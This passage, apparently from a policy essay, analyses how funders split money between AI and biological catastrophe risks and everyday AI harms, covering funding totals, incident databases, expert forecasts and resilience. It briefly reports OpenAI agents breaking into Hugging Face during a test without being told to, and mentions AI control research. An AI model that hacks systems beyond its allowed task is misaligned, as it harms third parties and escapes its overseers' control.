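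An equal split isn't the best one, though. If spending ten times as much does twice as much good, η is about 0.7, and the equal-marginal-return rule would give 53% of the budget to the best worldview and about 5% to each of the others, for a total of 15.7 units. If the best worldview were 100 times as good as the others, the rule would give it almost 99%. Karnofsky accepts that the argument works only when the worldviews have reasonably similar expected value, which supporters of each worldview tend to deny.

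The other reason is that the worldviews may not share a scale. Some people care about animals as much as people and others don't, and evidence can't settle who is right. Karnofsky imagines people with different worldviews making an agreement before they know which of them will be rich. They might agree that whoever ends up with most of the money should give some to everyone's favourite cause. With the same diminishing returns, the rich person would lose half of what they could have achieved by their own standards, while the others would gain a great deal.

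This argument is more convincing when the choice is between animals and people than when it is between rare catastrophes and frequent failures. Someone who works on pandemics and someone who works on malaria can both want to prevent deaths. They disagree mainly about probabilities, which are hard to estimate but have a common scale. The disagreement becomes as deep as the one about animals only when the case for preventing a catastrophe depends on people who don't yet exist.

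According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and had passed $150 million by September 2026, while AI safety grants were on course to pass $1 billion for the year. Funding for GiveWell's recommendations is about the same as the AI total, but Coefficient Giving has not published a calculation that derives one from the other. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says that it equalizes marginal returns "within and sometimes across cause areas". The letter also argues that a growing funder should worry less about the marginal dollar and more about creating organizations that don't exist yet. This is a fair criticism of equalizing marginal returns, because that rule takes the list of opportunities as given.

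### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The rule needs a finite expected loss for every threat. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that some catastrophes may not have one. He called the underlying result the dismal theorem.

It combines two common assumptions. The first is that an extra dollar is worth more to poorer people. In a standard model, halving someone's consumption makes an extra dollar worth four times as much to them, and its value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Let *s* be the severity of a catastrophe that reduces consumption to a fraction *e*^(−*s*) of its former level. The catastrophe then multiplies the value of an extra dollar by *e*^(2*s*), which rises about sevenfold each time *s* increases by one.

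The second assumption is that the probabilities fall only as a power of *s*. We have to estimate the spread of climate outcomes from limited data, and uncertainty about the spread makes extreme outcomes more likely than a bell curve would suggest. Because *e*^(2*s*) grows faster than any power of *s*, the expected value of one more guaranteed dollar in the future is infinite. If the probabilities followed a bell curve, they would eventually fall much faster than the value rises, and the expected value would be finite.

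A funder could not use this result. If one threat had infinite weight, it would get the entire budget, and if two did, the rule would not determine how to divide the money between them.

To avoid concluding that society should spend everything on the climate, Weitzman limited how bad an outcome could be, based on the value people place on their lives. He warned that cost-benefit results would then depend heavily on that limit. William Nordhaus, in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), objected that the theorem holds only under restrictive conditions. The theorem implies that people would pay an unlimited amount to avoid a tiny chance of losing all consumption, and nobody behaves like that. Robert Pindyck's *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) showed that if the value of an extra dollar has an upper limit, a thin-tailed distribution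 can justify as much spending as a heavy-tailed one.

The infinite return also need not lead to unlimited spending, because it applies only to the first guaranteed dollar. Once people are certain to have at least some consumption, each extra dollar has a finite return.

The critics are right that the infinity comes from the model. But Weitzman's more modest point still holds, for epidemics and AI as well as for climate. When the worst outcomes account for most of the expected loss, the result of the analysis depends on how the analyst treats events that nobody has observed.

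### Several catastrophes at once

Even with finite losses, the basic rule assumes that the benefit of reducing one threat doesn't depend on the others. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that this can fail for very large projects. They measure the benefit of averting a catastrophe as the share of consumption that society would permanently give up to be rid of it, and measure the cost in the same way. Their numerical example has seven catastrophes:

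| Catastrophe | Share society would give up to avert it alone | Cost of averting it | Avert it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very severe virus | 15.9% | 2% | Yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | 8.6% | 3% | Yes |
| Floods | 6.1% | 2% | Yes |
| Storms | 5.1% | 2% | Yes |
| Climate catastrophe | 4.8% | 4% | No |
| Bioterrorism | 4.7% | 3% | Yes |
| Earthquakes | 1.1% | 1% | No |

Each project is worth its cost if it is the only one under consideration, yet society should carry out only five of the seven.

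If *p* is the share of consumption society would give up to avert a danger, the welfare benefit of averting it in this version of the model is *p*/(1 − *p*). The benefits of several projects add up, while their costs multiply because each project takes a share of what the earlier ones left. The five worthwhile projects have a combined benefit of 0.45, and the climate project would add 0.05. That would raise welfare by a factor of 1.50/1.45, which is worth 3.4% of consumption, less than the 4% the project costs. With the five other dangers gone, people can expect a richer future, so they will give up less of today's consumption to improve it further.

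The inputs are rough guesses. In the model, a bioterrorist attack has a 4% chance of happening each year and causes an average loss of about 3% of consumption. That loss looks high, since no attack has come close to it. The list of projects to carry out depends on these numbers, though the conclusion about interdependence doesn't.

Most funders can ignore this effect, because it disappears when projects are small. A foundation that spends $1 billion in a world economy of more than $100 trillion won't noticeably change how much wealth people expect to have.

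Dangers that could end humanity interact in the opposite direction. Work on one extinction risk is worth a little more when the other risks are also being reduced, because averting one danger only helps if no other danger kills everyone. If two independent dangers each have a 10% chance of causing extinction, the chance of survival is 81%. Eliminating one raises it to 90%, a gain of nine percentage points, and eliminating the second raises it to 100%, a gain of ten. At realistic probabilities this effect is also small.

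### Estimates of what biosecurity could achieve

Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who now runs Coefficient Giving's biosecurity programme, tried to quantify one such danger in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017). They assumed that spending $250 billion on biosecurity would reduce the chance of human extinction from biological causes over a century by 1% of its existing level. They also assumed that extinction would mean the loss of 10^16 years of life, equivalent to ten billion people living for another million years.

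The cost per year of life saved is then $250 billion divided by the product of three numbers: the chance of extinction in the century, the years of life at stake and the 1% reduction. If the chance of extinction is 2%, this comes to 12.5 cents. Three ways of estimating the chance give very different results:

| Basis of the estimate | Chance of extinction per century | Cost per year of life |
|---|---|---|
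| Survey of experts | 0.05% to 2% | $0.13 to $5 |
| Research on potential pandemic pathogens | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 |
| Power law fitted to past attacks and wars | 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 |

The highest cost is about 13,000 times the lowest. Biosecurity could be 800 times better or 16 times worse than Coefficient Giving's current bar of $100 for a year of healthy life.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie conclude that reducing extinction risk can be more cost-effective than reducing smaller biological risks, even on conservative estimates. But the table varies only the chance of extinction, and two other assumptions are at least as uncertain. Nobody knows whether $250 billion would reduce the risk by 1%, by 20% or not at all. The record of American biodefense suggests the reduction would depend greatly on what the money bought.

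The assumption of a million-year future affects the estimates even more. If we count only ten billion people with an average of 40 years left to live, the years at stake fall by a factor of 25,000. The lowest estimate rises to about $3,000 per year of life, and the highest to about $40 million. These estimates leave out the added benefit of preventing smaller pandemics. A case for biosecurity can rest on ordinary pandemics and people alive today, but it needs its own calculation.

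### Fanaticism

If extinction would cause the loss of 10^16 years of life, even a very small chance of it can dominate a budget. Suppose a frequent failure kills 6,000 people a year, who each lose 50 years of life, or 300,000 years in total. A speculative threat has a one-in-a-billion chance each year of causing extinction, so its expected loss is ten million years of life annually. If both threats are equally tractable, the speculative one should get 97% of the budget with logarithmic returns and 99.9% with square-root returns. If its chance is instead one in a trillion, which no evidence could distinguish from one in a billion, its share with logarithmic returns falls to 3%.

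Philosophers call the view that accepts such results fanaticism. It holds that any guaranteed benefit, however large, is worse than any chance, however small, of a large enough benefit. Most people find this absurd, but Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) argues that rejecting it has worse consequences.

The central argument starts with a certain benefit, then repeatedly reduces its probability by 0.1% and makes it ten times larger. Each step seems an improvement. After 10,000 steps the chance of getting anything is about 1 in 22,000, and after 50,000 it is less than one in a billion trillion. If each step is an improvement and improvements add up, the last gamble must be better than the certain benefit. Anyone who disagrees has to refuse some step, which means that at some point no increase in the benefit could make up for a tiny loss of probability.

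Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas describe three options in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024). A theory of choice can be reckless and accept every trade in the chain. It can be timid and refuse one, passing up a gain, however large, to avoid a slight increase in risk. Or it can deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. All three are hard to accept, and Beckstead and Thomas don't claim to have found a fourth that is easier to accept.

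This problem affects fewer real decisions than it might seem, because the chance of a disaster is different from the chance that one grant prevents it. Both groups in Clancy's forecasting tournament put the chance of a catastrophic engineered pathogen above 1%, which is not tiny. A single $10 million grant might have only a 1 in 12,500 chance of preventing a catastrophe, but a small contribution to any large project is also unlikely to be decisive, and people don't consider it fanatical to pay for one stretch of a levee. The objection is strongest when the danger is so unlikely that even a fully funded field would probably make no difference.

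### Caps, discounts and buckets

A funder can cap how much harm counts. If the cap is the loss of everyone now alive, about eight billion people with 40 years left each, the one-in-a-billion threat has an expected loss of 320 years of life instead of ten million, and its share of the budget with logarithmic returns falls to 0.1%. The drawback is what Beckstead and Thomas call timidity. If two catastrophes both kill enough people to reach the cap, the funder has no reason to prefer the one that humanity recovers from. The level of the cap also practically determines how the budget is divided, and there is no neutral way to choose it.

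Funders can also discount weak evidence, as Karnofsky proposed in *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally* (2011), when he was at GiveWell. The funder starts with a belief about how good projects usually are and moves away from it only as far as the evidence justifies. Suppose projects usually achieve about one unit of good per dollar, with a standard deviation of one. An estimate of 10 with a standard error of one should raise the expected value to 5.5. An estimate of 1,000 with a standard error of 1,000 should raise it only to 1.001, so the funder would favor the project with the lower but more reliable estimate.

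This is sensible protection against exaggerated claims, and it would have helped in 2001, when officials had no threat analysis to support the scenarios that frightened them. But the calculation assumes that project quality follows a bell curve, which makes a project worth 1,000 units practically impossible. If projects follow a power law, as the forum post on diminishing returns assumes, the discount should be much smaller. The discount is also largest for dangers with no track record, and a funder who applied it strictly before 2020 might have given mRNA vaccines very little.

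A cruder way to discount small probabilities is to ignore any below some threshold, such as 1 in 10,000. The result depends on how the funder divides up the dangers. An overall risk of 1 in 1,000 from engineered pathogens would count, but if the funder listed 20 pathogens separately, each with a chance of 1 in 20,000, it would ignore them all. American biodefense officials assessed threats agent by agent.

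A funder who divides the budget into separate buckets doesn't have to calculate a single best allocation across all harms. If 30% is reserved for rare catastrophes, the funder can't lose more than that to a mistaken estimate of a tiny probability, and can't neglect catastrophes completely because the evidence about them is weak. The drawback is that marginal returns will almost certainly differ between buckets, so moving money between them would do more good, although the funder may not know in which direction. Within the catastrophe bucket, the most speculative danger can still crowd out the others, so the funder also needs some discount for weak evidence there.

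Of these replies, buckets combined with a moderate discount seem the most practical for a funder who can't narrow the probabilities, because they limit the damage from one bad estimate. However, someone still has to choose the 30%. Coefficient Giving bases the division on how credible it finds each worldview and admits that it has no "precise formula."

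## Where AI safety money goes and which AI harms have been recorded

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, so how it divides its budget matters a great deal to the field. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organizations) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million.

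Other funders are much smaller or have only recently started. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, was finalizing more than $130 million in grants within months of starting its AI programme, according to Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI*. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists £415 million of new spending on AI security. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed more than $50 million in 2025, according to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, though some of that went to work on nuclear weapons.

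Some of the largest funding announcements mostly cover work other than AI safety. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor promises at least $1 billion over a year, but this also covers medical research, jobs and community programmes. It includes more than $125 million for scientific datasets, described in *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026), and probably the $50 million for 163 local nonprofits described in *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026).

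None of these funders publishes a breakdown of its AI grants by threat type, but their stated priorities and largest grants give a rough idea of where the money goes.

### What the funders say they are paying for

The largest single grants go to work on loss of control. Coefficient Giving's biggest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organization for research on alignment, or getting AI systems to act as people intend. Redwood Research is getting more than $70 million over two years. It is known for its work on AI control, which develops methods for using AI systems safely even if they are trying to misbehave.

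Government and science funders support similar work on a smaller scale. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* reports more than £27 million for over 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The Institute's *Our priority research areas* says the fund exists to reduce risks from misaligned AI, so all of its money counts as loss-of-control funding. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* says OpenAI contributed £5.6 million. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, gave $10 million to 27 projects in its first AI safety programme. In 2026 it offered grants of up to $5 million each. The first research aim in *Schmidt Sciences’ request for proposals on the Science of Trustworthy AI* is to describe and forecast misalignment.

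Governments spend more on deliberate attacks. The British package divides like this:

| Purpose | £ millions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Biological threats | 165 | 40% |
| Cyber defence | 130 | 31% |
| AI Security Institute, which tests new models | 120 | 29% |

The biological money includes £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect outbreaks and £65 million for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures. This spending is dual-purpose, since both should also help against natural epidemics. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) puts the laboratory's backing at up to £300 million, but up to £200 million of that is credit for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The credits probably cost the companies much less than their face value, and the laboratory can't use them to pay staff.

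These funders also support work on everyday harms, but with less money. The OpenAI Foundation's AI programme has four areas: biological threats, cyber threats, model safety and the effects of AI on young people. Zaremba doesn't say how much each will receive. According to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026), Coefficient Giving has set aside $10 million to $30 million for work on how AI affects health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. That is at most 3% of what it expects to spend on AI safety this year. The British government has also promised £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes awards of up to £200,000 for research on problems that include AI failures in hospitals, banks and energy grids.

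The main philanthropic money for addressing present harms comes from a different group of donors. In October 2025 ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, formed Humanity AI and pledged $500 million over five years for work on democracy, education, labour, culture and security. Cummings (2026), in *Humanity AI's $18M Pooled Fund Just Reshaped AI Philanthropy*, reports that Humanity AI announced its first $18 million or so in May 2026, though the amounts she lists don't add up to that total. If the foundations keep their pledge, they will spend about $100 million a year, a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to spend in 2026.

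Some work is useful against nearly every threat. Epoch AI, which measures how capable AI systems are and how fast they improve, is getting $68 million over three years from Coefficient Giving. The British institute's tests cover several dangers. AI companies and foundations set up the AI Safety Fund in 2023 with a little over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The fund asked for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients, who share just over $5 million.

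### One grant list, sorted by threat

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organizes giving for Jaan Tallinn, publishes every grant. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists 88 recommendations worth $34.3 million, of which about $9.7 million depends on recipients raising matching donations. The fund plans to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026.

The fund's method closely resembles the equal-marginal-return rule. Twelve evaluators each estimate how useful another dollar would be to each applicant as its grant grows. Tallinn makes similar estimates of how far to rely on each evaluator, and software combines them. The fund therefore compares the value of the next dollar across very different projects, but the comparison depends entirely on the evaluators' judgement.

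*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes about $29.4 million, or 86% of the funding, to AI and $2.6 million to biosecurity. The post doesn't divide the AI money further, so the table below divides it by threat type. A grant counts under a threat type only if the recipient works mainly on that type. Grants to organizations that work on several threats, or whose focus is unclear, are in the last row.

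| Main target | Grants | $ millions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 14 | 8.6 | 25% |
| Biological threats | 3 | 2.3 | 7% |
| Harms that are already common | 2 | 0.6 | 2% |
| Outside AI and biology | 3 | 0.9 | 3% |
| Shared, general or unclear | 66 | 21.9 | 64% |

The largest grants in the first row went to the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios of rapid AI progress, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI. Most of the biological money went to SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA. The two grants for common harms went to the Center for Humane Technology and a Cornell University laboratory that studies fairness in AI. Adding CivAI, which shows the public what AI can do, including deepfakes and scams, would raise the share for common harms from 2% to almost 4%.

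Like Sell and Watson's classification of biodefense budgets, this rule can overstate the shared part. Many of the policy groups in the last row worry mainly about catastrophe, so 25% is a minimum for loss of control. The last row also includes $548,000 for METR, which tests whether AI systems have dangerous abilities. The Responsible AI Collaborative, which runs the best-known database of AI incidents, isn't on the list.

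The fund tried to reserve some money for other concerns. It invited three evaluators to a "Fairness Track" and expected them to recommend $2 million to $4 million, but they recommended $1.8 million. Evaluators on a "Freedom Track" with the same expected range recommended $14 million. Evaluators often considered applications outside their own track, so these totals are an imperfect measure of demand. But they do suggest that setting up a separate track doesn't guarantee the money will be spent there.

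One donor's list can't represent the whole field. Tallinn is known for his concern about extinction, and a similar count of Humanity AI's grants would look very different. Nearly two-thirds of the money in this count has no single threat type, so the count is most useful as a warning about all totals by threat type.

### What company spending leaves out of view

AI companies don't publish their safety budgets in a form that outsiders can compare. Public figures therefore probably miss much of the spending on everyday failures, which companies have a commercial reason to fix. Outside funders may seem to neglect these failures partly because they expect companies to pay for fixing them.

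The figures companies announce can be hard to interpret. In September 2026 OpenAI committed $1 billion to protecting essential services from cyberattacks, but OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* describes this as subsidized access to its products, training, technical support and partnerships. A discount on a company's own product is useful to a hospital that needs it, but it also helps the company find customers and isn't equivalent to a $1 billion grant.

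The announcement came less than two months after an OpenAI agent, during a test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) links the commitment to the scrutiny that followed. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* likewise connects the British funding to security incidents during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models. Both programmes may have been in preparation before the incidents, but cyber defence is still the area where a vivid event and a large increase in funding most clearly coincide.

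### What the incident databases count

The AI Incident Database collects reports of events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026*, which relies on the database, gives 362 incidents for 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a separate monitor that uses software to search news articles from around the world. It finds hundreds of events a month, partly because it also includes hazards, meaning events that could plausibly have led to harm.

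Neither count measures how much harm AI does. A 55% rise could mean that AI systems became more dangerous, that more people used them, or that reporters and volunteers paid more attention. We would need to know how often people use AI for each purpose to separate these explanations, and companies rarely publish that.

Counting incidents also gives very different events the same weight. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup paid out about $25 million after a video call with deepfaked colleagues. This counts as one incident, as does a faked advertisement that cheats nobody. Around the start of 2026, users of the chatbot Grok made sexualized images of real people without their consent. A database can record the whole episode as a single entry, although the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualized images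 in 11 days.

Harm to chatbot users is even harder to count. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025, and the case received worldwide coverage. Two months later, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. Most would presumably have had such thoughts anyway, and some may have got help from ChatGPT. The figure doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, but it shows how little we could learn from the few cases that reach the courts.

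Faulty decisions are better documented when they happen in public. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a list of court cases involving AI-invented material, such as citations to judgments that don't exist, and by the spring of 2026 it had more than 1,000 entries. Courts publish their rulings, so he doesn't have to depend on newspapers. An employer who rejects a good applicant because of a faulty AI score usually leaves no public record, and the applicant may never learn the reason.

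Failures of AI agents, which act on a user's behalf over many steps, are probably reported more selectively than other AI harms. The Hugging Face breach became famous because it was new and involved two well-known companies. When an agent deletes a small firm's files, the firm has little reason to tell anyone.

Press-based counts therefore reflect how newsworthy a harm is, much as the Oregon newspaper's reports of deaths did. Reporters look for what is new, so the first case of a harm gets much more coverage than the thousandth, even though the harm is common by then. A funder who divided money in proportion to these counts would be following editors' choices about what to cover.

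The counts are useful for showing that a type of harm exists and how it happens, and they can reveal repeated failures by one product. To estimate how often harms occur, funders would do better to pay for surveys of victims, audits of particular systems, or access to company records, all of which cover harms that never reach the news.

### How likely experts think an AI catastrophe is

AI catastrophes have no incident counts, so the usual substitute is to ask people who study AI or have good forecasting records.

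*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median estimate of the chance that advanced AI leads to human extinction or something similarly bad was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%. About 15% of the researchers contacted took part, so those most interested in the subject may be overrepresented.

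The forecasting tournament that produced Clancy's estimates for engineered pathogens also asked about AI. Karger and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting Existential Risks*, give the median estimates for the period up to 2100:

| Outcome caused by AI | People with strong forecasting records | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
| Human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

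The two groups debated for months and were paid to persuade each other, but they hardly converged. If extinction means eight billion deaths, and we average the expected deaths over the 78 years from the tournament to 2100, the lower estimate gives about 390,000 deaths a year and the higher one about 3.1 million. Both figures are far larger than any count of deaths from AI so far, but they differ by a factor of eight, and there are no past cases that could show which group is right.

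The experts may deserve more weight than they once did. Coefficient Giving notes that experts have recently predicted the pace of AI progress more accurately than people with strong general forecasting records. But someone who correctly predicts how quickly AI improves can still be wrong about whether it will kill people. Experts may also have entered the field because they already believed in the danger, which would raise their estimates regardless of the evidence.

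### Evidence on biological and cyber attacks

Tests of what AI systems can do provide firmer evidence, but each covers only a single step towards a catastrophe. Companies report many of these tests in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a new model.

The system card for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, describes a trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25%, while those who also had the model averaged 63%. Anthropic could not rule out that the model would give real help to people with basic technical training, so it released the model with stronger safeguards. OpenAI took a similar precaution that summer.

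Producing a working weapon takes much more than a good written plan. In early 2026 the research group Active Site reported a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks attempting the kind of work needed to produce a virus. About 5% of those with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with 7% of those with only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but the trial was too small to measure a modest benefit precisely.

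These two results are compatible, because AI may help most with knowledge and planning while practical skill remains an obstacle. The Active Site trial used models from mid-2025, and AI has improved a great deal since then. The trial is good evidence that those models did not give novices the skills of a virologist, but it does not show how much current models would help a trained biologist, who already has the practical skill.

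The evidence on cyberattacks is much stronger because attacks have already happened. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations and had broken into a few of them, with the AI doing 80% to 90% of the work. In April 2026 Anthropic said a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave selected organizations access first so that they could fix their systems.

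Coefficient Giving describes the Hugging Face breach in July as a hack that OpenAI's agents coordinated over several days. Nobody appears to have told them to attack the company, so the breach is hard to classify as malicious use. It resembles a small-scale loss of control, although people did regain control. It would count as one more failure in the incident databases, but it matters mainly as evidence about a much larger danger.

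Cyberattacks therefore fall on both sides of the division between frequent failures and rare catastrophes. Small ones happen every day, and a very large one could disable hospitals or power grids. Data from the small ones can improve estimates for the large one, but no comparable data exist for AI-enabled biological weapons.

### Whether catastrophe crowds out present harms

Some researchers argue that talk of catastrophe takes attention and resources from people AI already harms. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell made this argument in March 2023 in response to an open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful models. They said the letter ignored exploited workers, synthetic media that reproduces discrimination, and the concentration of power in a few companies. A *Nature* editorial that June, *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday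 when AI poses risks today*, added that alarm about superintelligence benefits companies because it makes their products seem powerful and gives them more say in writing the rules.

The argument about companies' motives doesn't settle whether the danger is real, because a warning can be true even if the person giving it profits from it. Many of the scientists who signed such warnings also have no product to sell. The argument about resources matters more to funders, and there is more evidence on it.

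Others say catastrophe is the neglected part. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety, and asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on it. They also pointed out that a society can't wait for a catastrophe before preparing for it. Fraud, by contrast, already concerns banks and police, and courts can punish a lawyer who cites an invented case.

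Whether preventing AI catastrophe is still neglected depends on whose money we count. Philanthropists no longer seem to neglect it, since its main funder will spend about ten times as much this year as Humanity AI has pledged for an average year. If we include spending by companies, courts, banks and regulators, everyday harms probably get far more money than catastrophe does. Both amounts are small compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars a year that companies spend on building AI.

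Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the displacement argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a threat to humanity, described immediate harms such as bias, or described benefits. Participants then said how much various risks worried them.

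In Hoes and Gilardi's study, headlines about existential threats made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Whatever they read, participants worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards, and their sample was large enough to detect a fairly small distraction effect. The study is strong evidence against the idea that reading about one danger makes people stop caring about the other.

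The experiments are weaker evidence about funding, because someone can give both dangers the highest score on a survey, but a foundation can't spend the same dollar twice. Participants also read a few headlines once, whereas legislators and grantmakers have heard the arguments for years. News coverage is limited too. In the study of disaster relief, the Olympics reduced aid to disaster victims, even though no one had decided that the victims mattered less. If stories about superintelligence replace stories about welfare algorithms, readers may never get the chance to worry about both.

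The available evidence suggests that funding for catastrophic AI risks takes some money from work on other AI harms, but only to a limited extent and in some places. Most of Coefficient Giving's AI money would probably not have gone to work on biased algorithms if nobody had feared a catastrophe, just as Congress would probably not have given the anthrax money to health departments. Coefficient Giving's donors have supported work on catastrophic risks for a decade. Humanity AI also raised a large sum while funding for work on catastrophic risks was growing. The two kinds of work compete more directly within a fund of fixed size, such as Tallinn's.

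People may be scarcer than money. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its work, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. A researcher who can audit a hiring algorithm can often also test a model for dangerous abilities. If a funder offers much higher salaries for testing models, the audits may go undone even if their budget hasn't changed. NIAID's biodefense money had a similar effect on microbiologists.

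### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the choice between the two sides. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organizations are slow to adopt new methods. They also think estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy, so they recommend that governments choose measures that work reasonably well whichever forecast is right.

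Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favor resilience, which means making society better able to prevent, absorb and recover from harm wherever it comes from. They don't want to rely on the model alone, and they give phishing as an example. An AI system asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether it is for marketing or fraud, because the harmful part is the link or attachment that someone adds later. Email filters and browsers can check the link or attachment, so they are better places to stop the attack. Similarly, a company that sells synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences whether or not the customer used AI. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose limiting powerful AI to a few trusted companies, since this would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed to a single failure.

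Resilience has gained support among people who disagree about the danger from AI. Zaremba, who helped found OpenAI, writes that its early team thought benefiting society depended mainly on solving alignment, and that he now sees this as "only one part of the puzzle". Coefficient Giving's biosecurity programme also pays for protective equipment and systems that can detect any pathogen. These would be useful in a natural pandemic, so a funder can support them without deciding how likely an AI-enabled attack is.

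Resilience is weakest against loss of control. It works best when a society can survive the first failure and learn from it, and an AI system that people can't stop might not allow that. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such a system is unlikely to appear suddenly, since people would limit what it could do long before trusting it with important tasks. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, before any slow process of adoption could reveal the problem. The damage was limited and repairable, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that ordinary security measures help, but the breach counts against the idea that slow adoption will always provide a warning.

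Resilience also doesn't remove the need to choose, because email filters, DNA screening and alignment research compete for the same money. Narayanan and Kapoor argue persuasively that some spending is worthwhile under almost any forecast. But how much to add for dangers that only alignment research could prevent still depends on the probabilities they consider unreliable.

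## Dividing an AI safety budget with the biodefense record in view

A funder who distrusts every estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe still has to set a budget. Declining to name a probability doesn't help much, because any division of the money implies one. A hypothetical example shows how much depends on that probability.

Suppose frequent AI failures kill 2,000 people a year and a catastrophe would kill 10 million. Both figures are illustrative. If the two threats are equally tractable and returns are logarithmic, each threat's share of the budget should be proportional to its expected loss.

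| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths per year | Share to catastrophe | Share to frequent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 83% | 17% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 33% | 67% |
| 0.1% or 0.001%, equally likely (mean 0.0505%) | 5,050 | 72% | 28% |
| The same two estimates, geometric mean (0.01%) | 1,000 | 33% | 67% |

The last two rows start from the same beliefs but give very different budgets. A funder who wants to save the most lives should use the ordinary mean of the two estimates. If 0.1% is right, the expected loss is 10,000 lives a year, and if 0.001% is right, it is 100. With an even chance of each, the expected loss is 5,050. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the two estimates multiplied together, may look more sensible because it lies midway between them on a scale of powers of ten, but it gives an expected loss of only 1,000. That figure is ten times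 too low if the higher estimate is right and ten times too high if the lower one is, but the first error is 9,000 lives a year and the second is 900.

The mean is a fragile basis for the split because 99% of it comes from the higher estimate. If the funder gives that estimate a 10% chance of being right instead of 50%, the catastrophe's share falls from 72% to 35%. Changing the lower estimate tenfold in either direction keeps the share between 71% and 73%. The budget therefore depends mostly on how much weight the funder gives the highest credible estimate, which is also the estimate a vivid event is most likely to influence.

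Real forecasts disagree by even more. Clancy calculated from the forecasting tournament on engineered pathogens and other dangers that the experts put the yearly risk of extinction from new biological dangers at 140 times the figure given by people with strong forecasting records. No data can show how much weight a funder should give each group. Weighting them equally gives a mean about 70 times the lower figure, while giving the experts only a tenth of the weight gives a mean about 15 times the lower figure.

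### The price of salience

Suppose the true chance of the catastrophe is 0.01%, but after a frightening event funders act as if it were 0.1%. They spend 83% of the money on the catastrophe when they should spend 33%. We can measure the loss from this mistake by finding the smallest well-divided budget that would do as much good.

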